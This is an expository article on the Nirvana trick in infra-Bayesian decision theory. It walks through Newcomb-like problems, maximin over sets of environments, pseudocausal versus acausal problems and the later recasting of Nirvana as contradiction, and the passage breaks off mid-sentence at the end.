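# The Nirvana trick: how infra-Bayesianism handles Newcomb-like problems

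## Newcomb-like problems and worst-case planning before 2020

In decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, the Nirvana trick lets an agent that plans for the worst case handle situations in which something has predicted its behaviour. In the agent's model of the world, any wrong prediction leads to Nirvana, a fictitious event with infinite reward, so the worst case is always one in which the prediction comes true. The trick is part of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision for agents whose world is too complex for them to describe exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes under the name Diffractor, developed the theory and presented it in August 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The trick arose from two older problems: how to choose when a predictor is involved, and how to plan in a world that no available model fits.

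### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the standard case of a choice under prediction. Omega, a predictor powerful enough to simulate the agent, sets out two boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only box B, and nothing if Omega predicted that the agent would take both. Omega fills the boxes before the agent chooses. If the prediction is right, an agent that takes only box B gets $1,000,000 and an agent that takes both gets $1,000. If the prediction were wrong, the first agent would get nothing and the second would get $1,001,000.

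Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. The agent's choice can't change what is already in the boxes. If the agent thinks box B is full with probability p, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000p, while taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so taking both is better for every value of p.

Evidential decision theory ranks actions by their expected payoff given that the agent takes them. Taking only box B is good evidence that Omega predicted this choice and filled the box. If Omega is right with probability q, taking only box B is worth $1,000,000q, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − q). The theory therefore recommends taking only box B whenever q exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

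In March 2021, Kosoy argued on AXRP, a podcast on AI alignment research, that something is wrong with causal decision theory's advice in Newcomb's problem, because the people who take one box get a million dollars. Kosoy does not endorse evidential decision theory either, because it fails in XOR blackmail. In that problem, a blackmailer who can predict a homeowner's behavior sends a letter demanding money only when exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will pay on receiving the letter. An owner who receives the letter and decides to pay thereby gets evidence that the house has no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But paying has no effect on termites, so an owner who always refuses has them exactly as often as one who always pays, and never loses the money.

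### Counterfactual mugging and the choice of a policy

Causal and evidential decision theory both fail in counterfactual mugging. In Kosoy's version, Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. Before the flip, the expected value of being an agent that pays is ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $100 = $499,950, compared with $0 for an agent that refuses. Once the coin has landed heads, paying costs $100 and the agent can no longer win the million. Causal decision theory refuses because paying causes nothing good. Evidential decision theory also refuses, because the agent already knows the coin landed heads, so paying is no evidence of a prize.

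If offered a contract before the flip, either kind of agent would agree to bind itself to pay. Kosoy objects that without such outside help, the agent cannot do what it would have promised.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) makes the contract unnecessary by having the agent choose a policy rather than a single action. A policy is a complete rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history of actions and observations. The UDT agent picks the policy that is best as judged from before any observation, counting the effects of being predicted, and then carries it out. In Newcomb's problem, the agent acts only once and sees nothing beforehand, so choosing an action is much the same as choosing a policy. The difference matters in counterfactual mugging. The action of paying loses $100 whenever the agent can take it, but the policy of paying when asked also gains money when the coin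 lands tails and the agent isn't asked.

*Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021), a guide to the theory, illustrates the same point without coins, using Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who reads people well finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers a lift to town in return for a reward on arrival. A traveller who takes the best action at each step will promise the reward and then, once in town, keep the money. The driver can see this and drives on, but would give a lift to a traveller whose policy is to pay.

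UDT was a view about how agents ought to act, and by Kosoy's account nobody had fully defined it mathematically. The usual treatments start with a causal diagram that already includes Omega. Kosoy started instead with an agent that meets Omega and has to work out the situation for itself, which raised the question of what such an agent's model could look like.

### Worlds that no available model fits

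In the usual Bayesian answer, the agent starts with a set of hypotheses, each an exact probabilistic description of the environment. It assigns each a prior probability and updates these probabilities as it makes observations. If one of the hypotheses is true, the setting is called "realizable", and theorems guarantee that the agent's predictions will converge on what happens. If none is true, the setting is non-realizable and this guarantee no longer holds. Some results still hold if the environment is ergodic, which means roughly that it settles into a fixed statistical pattern in the long run. Kosoy considers ergodicity a poor description of any world worth acting in, because the universe settles down in that sense only at its heat death.

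Non-realizability is normal for an agent inside the world it is reasoning about. The agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must require less computation than the agent itself. The world contains the agent, and perhaps other, more complex agents, so an exact hypothesis about the world would exceed that limit. As adamShimi points out, knowing the true hypothesis would not help the agent if working out its consequences took too much computation.

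Self-reference leads to the same conclusion. An agent with a perfect forecast of its own next action could read the forecast and do the opposite. Omega's prediction is such a forecast, so an agent that could model Omega well enough to derive the prediction could also act against it. On AXRP, Kosoy therefore treats Newcomb-like problems as a special case of non-realizability, because when something in the environment predicts the agent, the agent cannot in turn predict it, and the true environment is missing from the agent's hypotheses.

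### Sets of environments and Murphy

An infra-Bayesian agent looks for properties of the world instead of trying to describe it exactly. Diffractor and Vanessa use the example of an endless sequence of bits in which "every other bit is a 0". Suppose these are the bits in even positions, and the agent knows nothing about the odd ones. The hypothesis is then the set of all probability distributions in which the even bits are certain to be 0. In some of these distributions the odd bits are all 1, in some they are random, and in some no computer could generate them. The agent assigns no probabilities to these distributions, and this kind of uncertainty is called Knightian uncertainty.

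In episode *14* of the podcast AXRP (2022), the host, Daniel Filan, asked what would be lost by averaging over the set and carrying on as a Bayesian. Kosoy mentioned a technical difficulty, that it is unclear what averaging over the set would mean in an infinite-dimensional space, but the main objection was that any average leads back to the Bayesian setting. An average is a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the odd bits. Suppose the average treats each odd bit as a fair coin flip, and the agent is offered a bet that wins $3 if the next odd bit is 1 and loses $1 if it is 0. The agent values the bet at $1 and accepts every time. If the odd bits are all 0, it loses $1 every round and never learns, because no run of zeros changes its estimate of the next flip. A cleverer prior would catch that pattern, but for any prior there is a sequence that has a 1 exactly where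 the prior gives 1 less than an even chance, and on that sequence the prior never gives the actual next bit more than an even chance.

An infra-Bayesian agent instead keeps the whole set and values a bet by its worst case. Some member of the set makes the next odd bit 0, so the bet is worth −$1 and the agent declines it. The agent accepts a bet that wins ten cents if the next even bit is 0 and loses $10 otherwise, because every member of the set makes that bit 0 and the bet is therefore worth ten cents even in the worst case.

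A sequence of bits does not respond to anything the agent does. For decisions the set has to contain environments, which give the chance of each next observation from the history and the actions taken. The rule for choosing among policies is maximin: for each policy, find the environment in the set where its expected utility is lowest, and choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest. In symbols, with B for the set, e for an environment, π for a policy and U for utility, the agent picks the π that maximises

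min over e in B of E[U | π, e].

The sequence calls whatever picks the worst environment "Murphy". Murphy is a figure of speech for the minimum in the formula, and the agent need not believe that an adversary exists. If the true environment is in the set, the agent can expect at least the value given by the formula, and more if that environment is better than the worst case.

The agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. It can hold many hypotheses, each a set, with an ordinary prior over them. It takes the minimum within each set, then averages these minimums, weighted by the prior. A hypothesis that leads to the worst outcome whatever the agent does lowers every policy's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice.

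Maximin causes trouble when the agent learns something halfway through. Diffractor and Vanessa show this with a fair coin that the agent sees before saying "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments. COPY pays 1 for naming the side that the coin shows and 0 otherwise. REVERSE HEADS pays 0.5 on tails whatever the agent says, and on heads pays 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The four policies have these expected rewards:

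| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best policy is to always say "tails". Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent then discards the tails branch, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to stick to its plan.

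The remedy is to keep counting the reward each environment would have given on tails, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS after weighting by the chance of tails. Saying "heads" is then worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent says "tails" as planned. Infra-Bayesian updating stores this extra term alongside each probability distribution, so that an agent that updates its beliefs still follows the policy it would have chosen at the start. Kosoy calls counterfactual mugging the perfect example of what goes wrong without this term, because there too the value of a policy depends partly on a branch that did not occur.

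Much of this had precedents. Imprecise probability, which replaces single distributions with sets of them, was an established subject with uses in mathematical economics. adamShimi also points to Kosoy's earlier paper *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models*, which already treated hypotheses as sets that the truth might fall into, but its guarantees covered the accuracy of predictions, not reward. Kosoy had also written several posts about incomplete models. Diffractor set out to condense these into one short article and found that the mathematics did not quite work. Kosoy then found a more general version that did, and after five months the article had become the 2020 sequence, which replaced the earlier posts.

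### Actions, policies and the missing hypothesis

A set of environments can represent an agent's ignorance about Omega, but this alone does not make a maximin agent take only box B in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent does not know what Omega has done and puts two environments in its set, one with box B full and one with box B empty. Taking box B alone yields $1,000,000 in the first and $0 in the second. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and $1,000. The worst case is $0 for taking box B alone and $1,000 for taking both, so the maximin agent takes both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends.

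The same happens in counterfactual mugging. Suppose one environment pays the million on tails and the other pays nothing. An agent that pays when asked expects $499,950 in the first environment and −$50 in the second, while an agent that refuses expects $500,000 and $0. A maximin agent therefore refuses, because the worst case is $0 rather than −$50.

Both calculations include combinations that an accurate Omega rules out, such as a full box B in front of an agent that takes both boxes. Adding the hypothesis "Omega predicts what I will do" would exclude them, but Kosoy explained on AXRP that this is not a legitimate hypothesis in the standard framework. There, the agent alternates between acting and observing, and a hypothesis gives the probabilities of the observations. An ordinary environment responds to the actions the agent has taken, whereas Omega responds to the agent's policy, including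 what it would do in situations that never arise. In counterfactual mugging, for example, an agent that sees tails has taken no action, but its reward depends on what it would have done on heads.

The third of Diffractor and Vanessa's three initial requirements addressed this mismatch. The theory should be able to express any UDT problem, meaning any problem in which the environment cares about what the agent would do, using only environments that respond to what the agent does. They thought this might be possible because Murphy looks at the agent's policy before choosing an environment, so the policy can already affect which environment the agent meets, even though no single environment in the set depends on it. This influence doesn't help in the two examples above, because Murphy leaves box B empty and withholds the million whatever the policy is. The agent needs a set in which Murphy does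 worse by choosing an environment where Omega has guessed wrong, and the Nirvana trick creates one by giving the agent infinite reward when Omega guesses wrong.

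## The first version, August 2020

Diffractor and Vanessa sketched the trick in the introduction to their sequence and worked it out in the third post, which appeared on 27 August 2020. The trick turns one policy-dependent environment into a set of ordinary ones. A policy-dependent environment takes the agent's policy as an input, alongside the history and the latest action. Fixing the policy leaves an ordinary environment, just as fixing x = 3 in f(x, y) leaves a function of y alone.

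### The construction

The construction has four steps:

1. List every policy the agent might have.
2. For each policy on the list, build an environment in which Omega has predicted that policy. This is the environment's hard-coded policy, and it stays the same whatever the agent does.
3. Add a rule to every environment: if the agent's action ever differs from the one that the hard-coded policy gives for the same history, the next observation is Nirvana, which ends the history and counts as infinite reward.
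4. Put all these environments into one set and let Murphy choose from it.

In symbols, let e(π′) be the environment with hard-coded policy π′. The agent picks the policy π that maximises

min over π′ of E[U | π, e(π′)].

If π′ is the same as π, the agent never contradicts the prediction and gets what it would get from an accurate Omega. If π′ is different and the difference has any chance of showing in the agent's actions, the expected utility is infinite, so Murphy doesn't choose that environment. So if every difference has some chance of showing, the minimum is always at π′ = π, and the agent ranks policies as UDT recommends, by their expected utility when Omega predicts them correctly. It does so even though each environment in the set only compares the action taken with an action fixed in advance and doesn't respond to the agent's policy.

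### Newcomb's problem with and without Nirvana

The agent in Newcomb's problem has two policies, so the set contains two environments. Without the Nirvana rule, the payoffs are the ones that led the maximin agent to take both boxes:

| Agent's policy | Hard-coded: take only box B | Hard-coded: take both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

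The rule changes the two entries in which the prediction is wrong:

| Agent's policy | Hard-coded: take only box B | Hard-coded: take both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | ∞ | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent now takes only box B.

The rule also makes the agent pay in counterfactual mugging, where the maximin agent had refused. If the hard-coded policy is to pay, an agent that pays expects $499,950. If the hard-coded policy is to refuse, the coin still lands heads half the time, and the agent then contradicts the prediction by paying. A one-half chance of infinite reward has infinite expected value, so the worst case for paying is $499,950. The worst case for refusing is $0, in the environment that correctly predicts the refusal.

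### Why the reward is infinite

A large finite reward would be enough in both examples. In Newcomb's problem, any reward above $1,000,000 makes a wrong prediction the worse choice for Murphy. In counterfactual mugging, the reward must exceed $999,900, because the agent collects it only half the time. The required reward grows as the chance of exposing a wrong prediction shrinks.

The sequence illustrates this with Transparent Newcomb, in which the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. One box holds $1. Omega puts $100 in the other if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Suppose Omega makes a mistake 1% of the time, filling the box when it meant to leave it empty or the reverse. The agent still reaches Nirvana only by taking an action that contradicts the hard-coded policy, so Omega's mistake does not lead there by itself.

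The best policy is to take one box if the $100 is there and both if it isn't. If the hard-coded policy is the same, the agent expects

0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $1 = $99.01.

Now suppose the hard-coded policy is to take both boxes in either case. Omega leaves the box empty 99% of the time, and the agent takes both boxes, as predicted, for $1. In the remaining 1%, the agent finds the box full, takes only that one and contradicts the prediction. If Nirvana is worth N dollars, the agent expects

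0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × N.

Murphy avoids this environment only if N is greater than $9,802. With N = $1,000, for example, the wrong prediction is worth $10.99 to the agent, so Murphy chooses it. The agent would still prefer this policy to always taking both boxes, which is worth $2.00. But it would accept a sure $20 instead of playing, even though the game is worth $99.01 against the real Omega.

If Omega's error rate is ε, the reward has to exceed 99/ε − 98 dollars, which is about $99 million for an error rate of one in a million. No finite reward is enough for every error rate, but an infinite reward is, because any positive chance of it has infinite expected value.

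Diffractor and Vanessa also describe a bounded variant. Rewards at each step lie between 0 and 1, and Nirvana gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Later rewards count for less, so the total is finite. Suppose the agent plays Transparent Newcomb once, nothing else is at stake, and a reward of 1 corresponds to $101, the contents of both boxes when full. If the agent values each step at 99% of the one before, Nirvana is worth $101 / (1 − 0.99) = $10,100, which is just enough to make Murphy avoid the wrong prediction. At 98%, Nirvana is worth only $5,050, and Murphy chooses the wrong prediction. The bounded variant therefore works only when the situations that test a prediction are neither too unlikely nor too far in the future.

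In return, the bounded variant has neater mathematics. An infinite reward in a branch that did not occur would swamp the extra term that infra-Bayesian updating stores for such branches, so the 2020 update rule has to remove these cases first. Infinite rewards also interfere with combining several hypotheses under a prior, so the agent has to strip Nirvana from each hypothesis, combine them, and then put Nirvana back. Diffractor and Vanessa accepted these complications to reproduce UDT as fully as possible, and left the bounded variant for later. The 2021 account replaced the infinite reward with a contradiction.

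### Conditions on the agent and the environments

The infinite version works only if policies are deterministic, meaning they give one definite action for each history. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem flips a private coin to decide how many boxes to take. The agent contradicts the hard-coded policy half the time, whether that policy is to take only box B or to take both. Both environments are therefore worth infinity, so the worst case is infinite and flipping the coin looks better than taking only box B. The same is true of an agent that departs from its usual choice one time in a million. Adding randomized policies to the list of predictions doesn't help, because no single action contradicts a prediction of "one box with probability one half".

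Diffractor and Vanessa had another reason to exclude private coins. A private coin requires a source of randomness that nothing else in the world can observe or influence, and an agent may not have one. In their framework, randomness is part of the environment. The agent makes a definite decision to consult a random number generator, sees the result and acts on it. The generator may be biased, Omega may be able to read it, and using it may lower the agent's utility.

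This covers a version of Death in Damascus, a problem in which Death predicts which of two cities a traveller will be in and waits there. A traveller who picks a city always meets Death, but one who pays for a coin flip that Death cannot predict, and uses it to choose a city, escapes half the time. Buying the flip and following the result is a deterministic policy, so Death can predict the policy correctly without knowing how the coin will land.

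Murphy must also have at least one option without Nirvana for every policy the agent could follow. Otherwise, the agent would give up everything else to pursue an infinite reward it never receives. For example, if the set for Newcomb's problem left out the environment that predicts taking both boxes, an agent that took both would contradict the only remaining prediction. Its worst case would be infinite reward, so it would take both boxes and, against the real Omega, collect $1,000.

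The last condition is that changes to the policy in the far future have little effect on what happens now. Suppose the agent plays Newcomb's problem over and over, and Omega fills the box only if it predicts that the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds. The condition allows this, because changing the policy in round 1,000,000 affects nothing before round 999,900. It rules out an Omega that fills the box only if the agent will take one box in every future round, because then a change to the policy in any round, however late, could empty the box today.

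Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose Omega predicts the round n in which the agent will first press a button and pays $1 − $1/n at the start, or nothing if the agent will never press it. Pressing in round 2 earns 50 cents and pressing in round 100 earns 99 cents. Pressing one round later always earns more, so no round is the best one to press in.

### When a wrong prediction hides itself

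The trick can fail even when all the conditions above hold. In Transparent Newcomb, the 1% error rate gave the agent an occasional chance to contradict a wrong prediction. With a perfect Omega, that chance disappears. If the hard-coded policy is to take both boxes whether the box is full or empty, the box is always empty. An agent that would take one box if it saw the box full never gets the chance. It takes both boxes, as predicted, gets $1 and never reaches Nirvana.

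The agent has four policies, so there are sixteen combinations:

| Agent's policy | Hard-coded: one if full, both if empty | Hard-coded: always one | Hard-coded: always both | Hard-coded: both if full, one if empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One if full, both if empty | $100 | $100 | $1 | ∞ | $1 |
| Always one | $100 | $100 | ∞ | $0 | $0 |
| Always both | ∞ | ∞ | $1 | ∞ | $1 |
| Both if full, one if empty | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | $0 | $0 |

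Two policies tie for the highest worst case, at $1. One would earn $100 from the real Omega, and the other, always taking both boxes, would earn $1. Under maximin, the agent has no reason to prefer the better one. Always taking one box would also earn $100, but it has a lower worst case than either.

With a 1% error rate and infinite reward, by contrast, every combination with a wrong prediction is worth infinity. The worst cases, from the top row to the bottom, are $99.01, $99.00, $2.00 and $1.01, and the agent chooses correctly. A small chance of error thus greatly affects the agent's decision, although it hardly changes what each policy earns.

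### Pseudocausal and acausal problems

In the sequence, a problem is pseudocausal if a wrong prediction always leaves some chance that the agent reaches a situation showing the prediction was wrong. Kosoy told Filan (2021) on AXRP that in such problems, what happens cannot depend on the agent's choices in a counterfactual that has probability zero. The acausal class has no such requirement, so it also includes problems in which a wrong prediction can keep the agent from reaching any situation that would show it was wrong.

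The formal condition for a pseudocausal problem is that if a course of events is possible for an agent with one policy, and an agent with another policy would act the same way throughout, then those events must be possible for the second agent too. As adamShimi explains it, an environment in which two policies never lead to different actions should be possible for both or for neither.

Transparent Newcomb with a perfect Omega breaks this rule. An agent that always takes both boxes finds the $100 box empty. An agent that takes only the $100 box when it is full, and both boxes when it is empty, would also take both if it found the $100 box empty, but a perfect Omega never shows that agent an empty box.

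The standard problems divide as follows:

| Problem | Chance of exposing a wrong prediction | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 100% | Pseudocausal |
| Death in Damascus | 100% | Pseudocausal |
| Counterfactual mugging | 50% | Pseudocausal |
| XOR blackmail | The chance of termites, or of no termites | Pseudocausal |
| Transparent Newcomb, 1% error rate | At least 1% | Pseudocausal |
| Transparent Newcomb, perfect Omega | Can be zero | Acausal, not pseudocausal |
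| Parfit's hitchhiker, perfect driver | Can be zero | Acausal, not pseudocausal |

XOR blackmail shows that a perfect predictor need not cause trouble. Suppose the agent's house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cause $1,000,000 in damage, and a blackmailer demands $1,000 by letter. If the hard-coded policy is to refuse, the letter arrives only when there are termites, so an agent who would pay has a 1% chance of contradicting the prediction. If the hard-coded policy is to pay, the letter arrives only when there are no termites, so an agent who would refuse has a 99% chance of contradicting it. Murphy therefore has to match the prediction to the agent's policy. Refusing then costs $10,000 on average, while paying costs $10,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990, so the agent refuses.

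The Nirvana trick has trouble with perfect prediction when the agent has to give something up in a good situation to be allowed into it. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, the traveller has to pay the driver after reaching town. If the driver wrongly predicts that the traveller won't pay, the traveller stays in the desert and can never prove the driver wrong. The trick doesn't have this problem when the agent has to accept a loss in a bad situation to keep that situation from arising, because a wrong prediction then brings the situation about and gives the agent the chance to contradict it.

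### Adding and removing Nirvana

Two theorems in the third post show how much the construction covers. Both describe a hypothesis by listing, for each policy, the probability distributions over histories that Murphy can choose from. Diffractor and Vanessa regard this list as more fundamental than a set of environments, because adding an environment to a set sometimes makes no detectable difference. They call the hypothesis causal if the list comes from a set of ordinary environments, which may include Nirvana.

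By Theorem 3.1, adding Nirvana in the right places turns any pseudocausal hypothesis, which contains no Nirvana, into a causal one, and removing it again gives back exactly the original. Removing Nirvana from any causal hypothesis also leaves a pseudocausal one. These changes don't affect the values of policies, because Murphy never chooses a distribution with any chance of Nirvana. Someone who objects to infinite reward can therefore leave Nirvana out and work with the pseudocausal hypothesis directly, while someone who wants ordinary environments can add it. adamShimi counts this among the theory's most important philosophical results, because it converts confusing problems about predictors into problems where only actions matter.

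Theorem 6 shows that, for any utility function, the infra-Bayesian agent chooses the same policies as an agent that applies maximin directly to a set of policy-dependent environments, an approach called maximin UDT in the sequence. The theorem covers any such set in which the influence of distant policy changes fades at a common rate, whether the predictors are perfect, noisy or absent. If the set contains only one environment, the agent follows UDT. The theorem assumes that the agent already holds the right hypothesis. Whether an agent could learn it by meeting Omega repeatedly is a separate question.

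Theorem 6 also covers acausal problems, including Transparent Newcomb with a perfect Omega. The list for that problem gives $100 for either policy that takes one box when the big box is full, $1 for always taking both, and $0 for taking both when it is full and one when it is empty, so the agent earns $100. But no set of ordinary environments produces this list, even with Nirvana added. To recover such a set, Diffractor and Vanessa had to allow environments in which a wrong prediction has an infinitesimal but nonzero chance of being revealed.

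## The podcast account and the move to contradiction, 2021

In 2020, Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy built their set of environments from a decision problem they already understood. On the AXRP podcast in March 2021, Kosoy instead explained the trick by asking what model an agent would arrive at if it played Newcomb's problem or counterfactual mugging repeatedly.

### Why the agent can believe in Nirvana

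The agent can't use the hypothesis "Omega predicts what I will do", but it can always use the hypothesis that something in the environment makes predictions, writes them down out of sight and acts on them. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about what the predictions are. At some point the agent's action tests a prediction, and under this hypothesis, if the prediction is wrong, the agent enters a state of infinite utility.

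The agent will never observe anything that conflicts with this addition, because Omega is a good predictor and so the agent never learns what would happen if a prediction failed. Once the agent accepts the addition, its best policy is to act as if every prediction will be right, as in the 2020 construction.

A hypothesis in which a failed prediction costs the agent $1,000 fits the observations equally well. But Kosoy's argument only requires the agent's prior to include the infinite-utility hypothesis, because an infra-Bayesian agent is meant to learn and exploit any hypothesis that is true of its environment. Kosoy told Filan that such an agent always converges to UDT's payoff in a repeated pseudocausal problem. On this basis, Kosoy claimed that infra-Bayesianism is the first fully mathematical version of UDT, at least for a very large class of problems.

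Kosoy said that the infinite utility began as an ad hoc idea and that a forthcoming post would replace it with a contradiction. Filan then remarked that the infinite utility seemed like "kind of a hack".

### Transparent Newcomb and fairness

Filan also raised a known case where the trick fails, Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. In Filan's version, box A holds $1,000 and box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The trick fails when Omega fills box B only if the agent would take just that box after seeing it full. Kosoy pointed out that the trick works if Omega instead decides based on what the agent would do after seeing box B empty.

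In this second version, nothing depends on what the agent would do with a full box, so suppose it would take both. Its policy for an empty box B then gives these payoffs:

| Agent's policy if box B is empty | Hard-coded: take only box B | Hard-coded: take both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,001,000 | ∞ | $1,001,000 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing box B empty, it shows the agent an empty box B. The agent then takes only that box, which proves Omega wrong. The opposite mistake goes undetected, because an agent that would take both boxes if B were empty finds B full instead. But this mistake makes the agent richer, so Murphy would not choose it. Kosoy calls the problem effectively pseudocausal, since what the agent would do in a situation that never arises can affect the agent in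 only one direction.

Kosoy suggested that pseudocausality could be read as a fairness condition. Anyone can invent an Omega that punishes one particular kind of agent, so a decision theory should only have to succeed in fair problems. Defenders of causal decision theory have used this argument to excuse its poor result in Newcomb's problem. As Kosoy recounted on AXRP, Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that some fairness condition is needed, but proposed that a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on the algorithm it used to decide. Newcomb's problem meets that condition, so it can't be dismissed as unfair.

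Kosoy's condition allows the environment to punish an agent for what it will do later, or for what it would do in a situation that had some chance of arising, but not for what it would do in a situation with probability zero. Kosoy was unsure whether this condition is good enough. It counts an Omega that errs once in a billion games as fair and one that never errs as unfair, although an agent would earn almost the same from either. It also doesn't count it as the traveller's failure when a perfect driver leaves them in the desert.

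### Exploration and infinitesimal chances

Those who don't accept the condition can try to give every wrong prediction some chance of being exposed. One way is deliberate exploration, where the agent sometimes does the opposite of what it intends. Filan didn't see how this would help. If Omega wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes, it leaves box B empty, and the agent's random behavior then doesn't show what it would do if the box were full.

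Kosoy's answer depends on the order of events in the agent's model:

1. Omega predicts what the agent will intend to do.
2. A biased coin decides whether the agent will do what it intends or the opposite. Suppose the chance of the opposite is 1%.
3. Omega applies the coin's result to its prediction, and fills box B if this gives "take only box B".
4. The agent sees the box and forms an intention, and the coin's result turns the intention into an action.
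5. If the intention differs from the one Omega predicted, the agent reaches Nirvana.

Suppose the agent would intend to take only box B if it saw that the box was full, but Omega predicts that it would intend to take both. In 99% of cases, Omega leaves the box empty and the mistake stays hidden. In the other 1%, Omega expects the coin to turn "take both" into "take only box B", so it fills the box. The agent sees the full box and intends to take only that one. The coin makes it take both, but its intention has already contradicted the prediction. The wrong prediction now has a 1% chance of leading to infinite reward, so Murphy avoids it.

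The noise lowers the expected payoff to $990,010 for an agent that always intends to take only box B and that Omega predicts correctly. The agent gets $1,000,000 in 99% of cases. In the other 1%, it finds box B empty and takes both boxes for $1,000.

In defense of this repair, Kosoy noted that learning algorithms often need random exploration anyway. But *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, which considers random exploration in a different kind of agent, warns that even a small chance of a bad action can be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. At a rate of 1%, an agent does the opposite of what it intends about ten times in a thousand decisions. The larger problem, according to the post, is that random and deliberate actions may not be equally predictable. Kosoy's model avoids this problem by assuming that Omega knows how the coin landed before it fills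 the box. Filan's objection would still apply if Omega ignored the coin.

The other repair, from the 2020 post, uses infinitesimal chances. In that post's Transparent Newcomb, if the agent would contradict a prediction on seeing the $100, that wrong prediction is worth infinity at any positive error rate but only $1 at an error rate of zero.

Diffractor and Vanessa prevented this drop with "surmeasures". A measure gives each set of histories a weight, as a probability distribution does, but the total weight need not be 1. A surmeasure also labels each history that ends in Nirvana as possible or impossible. A history with zero weight can still be labelled possible, and then counts as having an infinitesimal chance, written 0⁺. Because the reward is infinite, Murphy avoids even this chance. This would not work with a finite reward, since an infinitesimal chance of a finite reward is worth practically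 nothing.

Kosoy said on AXRP that infinitesimals complicate the mathematics a lot, and called both repairs "a little hacky". Kosoy saw no deep philosophical justification for the added noise, though there might be one.

### From infinite reward to contradiction

The forthcoming post appeared in April 2021. In it, Diffractor replaced Nirvana with an empty set of possibilities.

When the agent learns something that rules out some members of a set, Murphy has fewer to choose from, so the worst case stays the same or improves. Contradictory information rules out every member and leaves the set empty. The minimum of a set is the largest number that no member falls below. An empty set has no members, so every number meets that condition. The minimum is therefore infinite, or 1 if utilities can only lie between 0 and 1, and this is the value of a contradiction, written ⊥.

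A commenter on *Kosoy’s infrabayesian monad □ is given by P+∘Δ∘(−+2)*, a post on the theory's mathematical structure, asked whether the Nirvana trick makes two readings of ⊥ equivalent. In one, the game ends with a reward, and in the other, the agent's observations contradict its assumptions. The two are equivalent for an agent that plans for the worst case. Diffractor proved that replacing ⊥ with a permanent Nirvana state of the same value leaves the value of every policy unchanged.

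### How updating produces Nirvana

Diffractor also showed that these contradictions arise without anyone adding them to the model. The argument starts with a hypothesis that describes whole histories of the world from the outside and treats the agent's actions as events like any others. To find out what would happen if it took some action, the agent updates on the statement "I take this action".

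An infra-Bayesian update has to assign a value to the outcomes it rules out. When the agent updates on an observation, that value is the reward it would have received in the other branches. Diffractor argues that an agent updating on its own action no longer cares what would have followed a different action, so the value can be a constant. The natural candidates are 0 and 1.

Suppose the set contains two distributions. The first gives the action a 20% chance, the second gives it an 80% chance, and under both the action leads to a utility of 0.5. If ruled-out outcomes are worth 0, the distributions' values are 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the first is the worst case merely because it gives the action a low probability. If ruled-out outcomes are worth 1, the values are 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 and 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the second is the worst case. The second is the more sensible distribution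 to use for judging the action's consequences, because it gives the action a high probability.

Diffractor proved that using 1 is the same as keeping every outcome that fits the action and sending the rest to ⊥, which is the Nirvana rule. A history in which the agent takes a different action contradicts the statement "I take this action", and a contradiction has the best possible value.

The result is easiest to picture with what Diffractor calls destinies, which are complete histories of actions and observations, fixed in advance. As long as the agent acts as its destiny specifies, it receives the next observation in that destiny. If it does anything else, the outcome is ⊥.

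Newcomb's problem has two destinies. In one, the agent takes only box B and finds $1,000,000, and in the other, it takes both boxes and finds $1,000. Murphy has to choose the destiny that is consistent with the agent's action. Taking only box B makes the $1,000 destiny inconsistent, so Murphy has to choose the $1,000,000 one, even though the action doesn't put the money in the box. The agent therefore takes only box B.

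This gives the trick a better justification but doesn't extend it to more problems. In Transparent Newcomb with a perfect Omega, the agent's best policy is consistent with the destiny in which the box is empty and the agent takes both boxes, so the agent can't rule that destiny out. To represent the problem, Diffractor had to attach the agent's whole policy to each destiny. Under some technical conditions, a model with hidden states in which some transitions lead to ⊥, like the one from 2025, always describes a pseudocausal problem.

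If ⊥ is worth only 1, it may not be enough to deter Murphy. Diffractor found a condition under which it is. Suppose Omega predicts one policy and the agent follows another, and let x be an upper limit on the utility of ordinary outcomes, with 0 as the lower limit. Allowing Omega to make mistakes leaves the agent's worst case unchanged if, for every such pair of policies,

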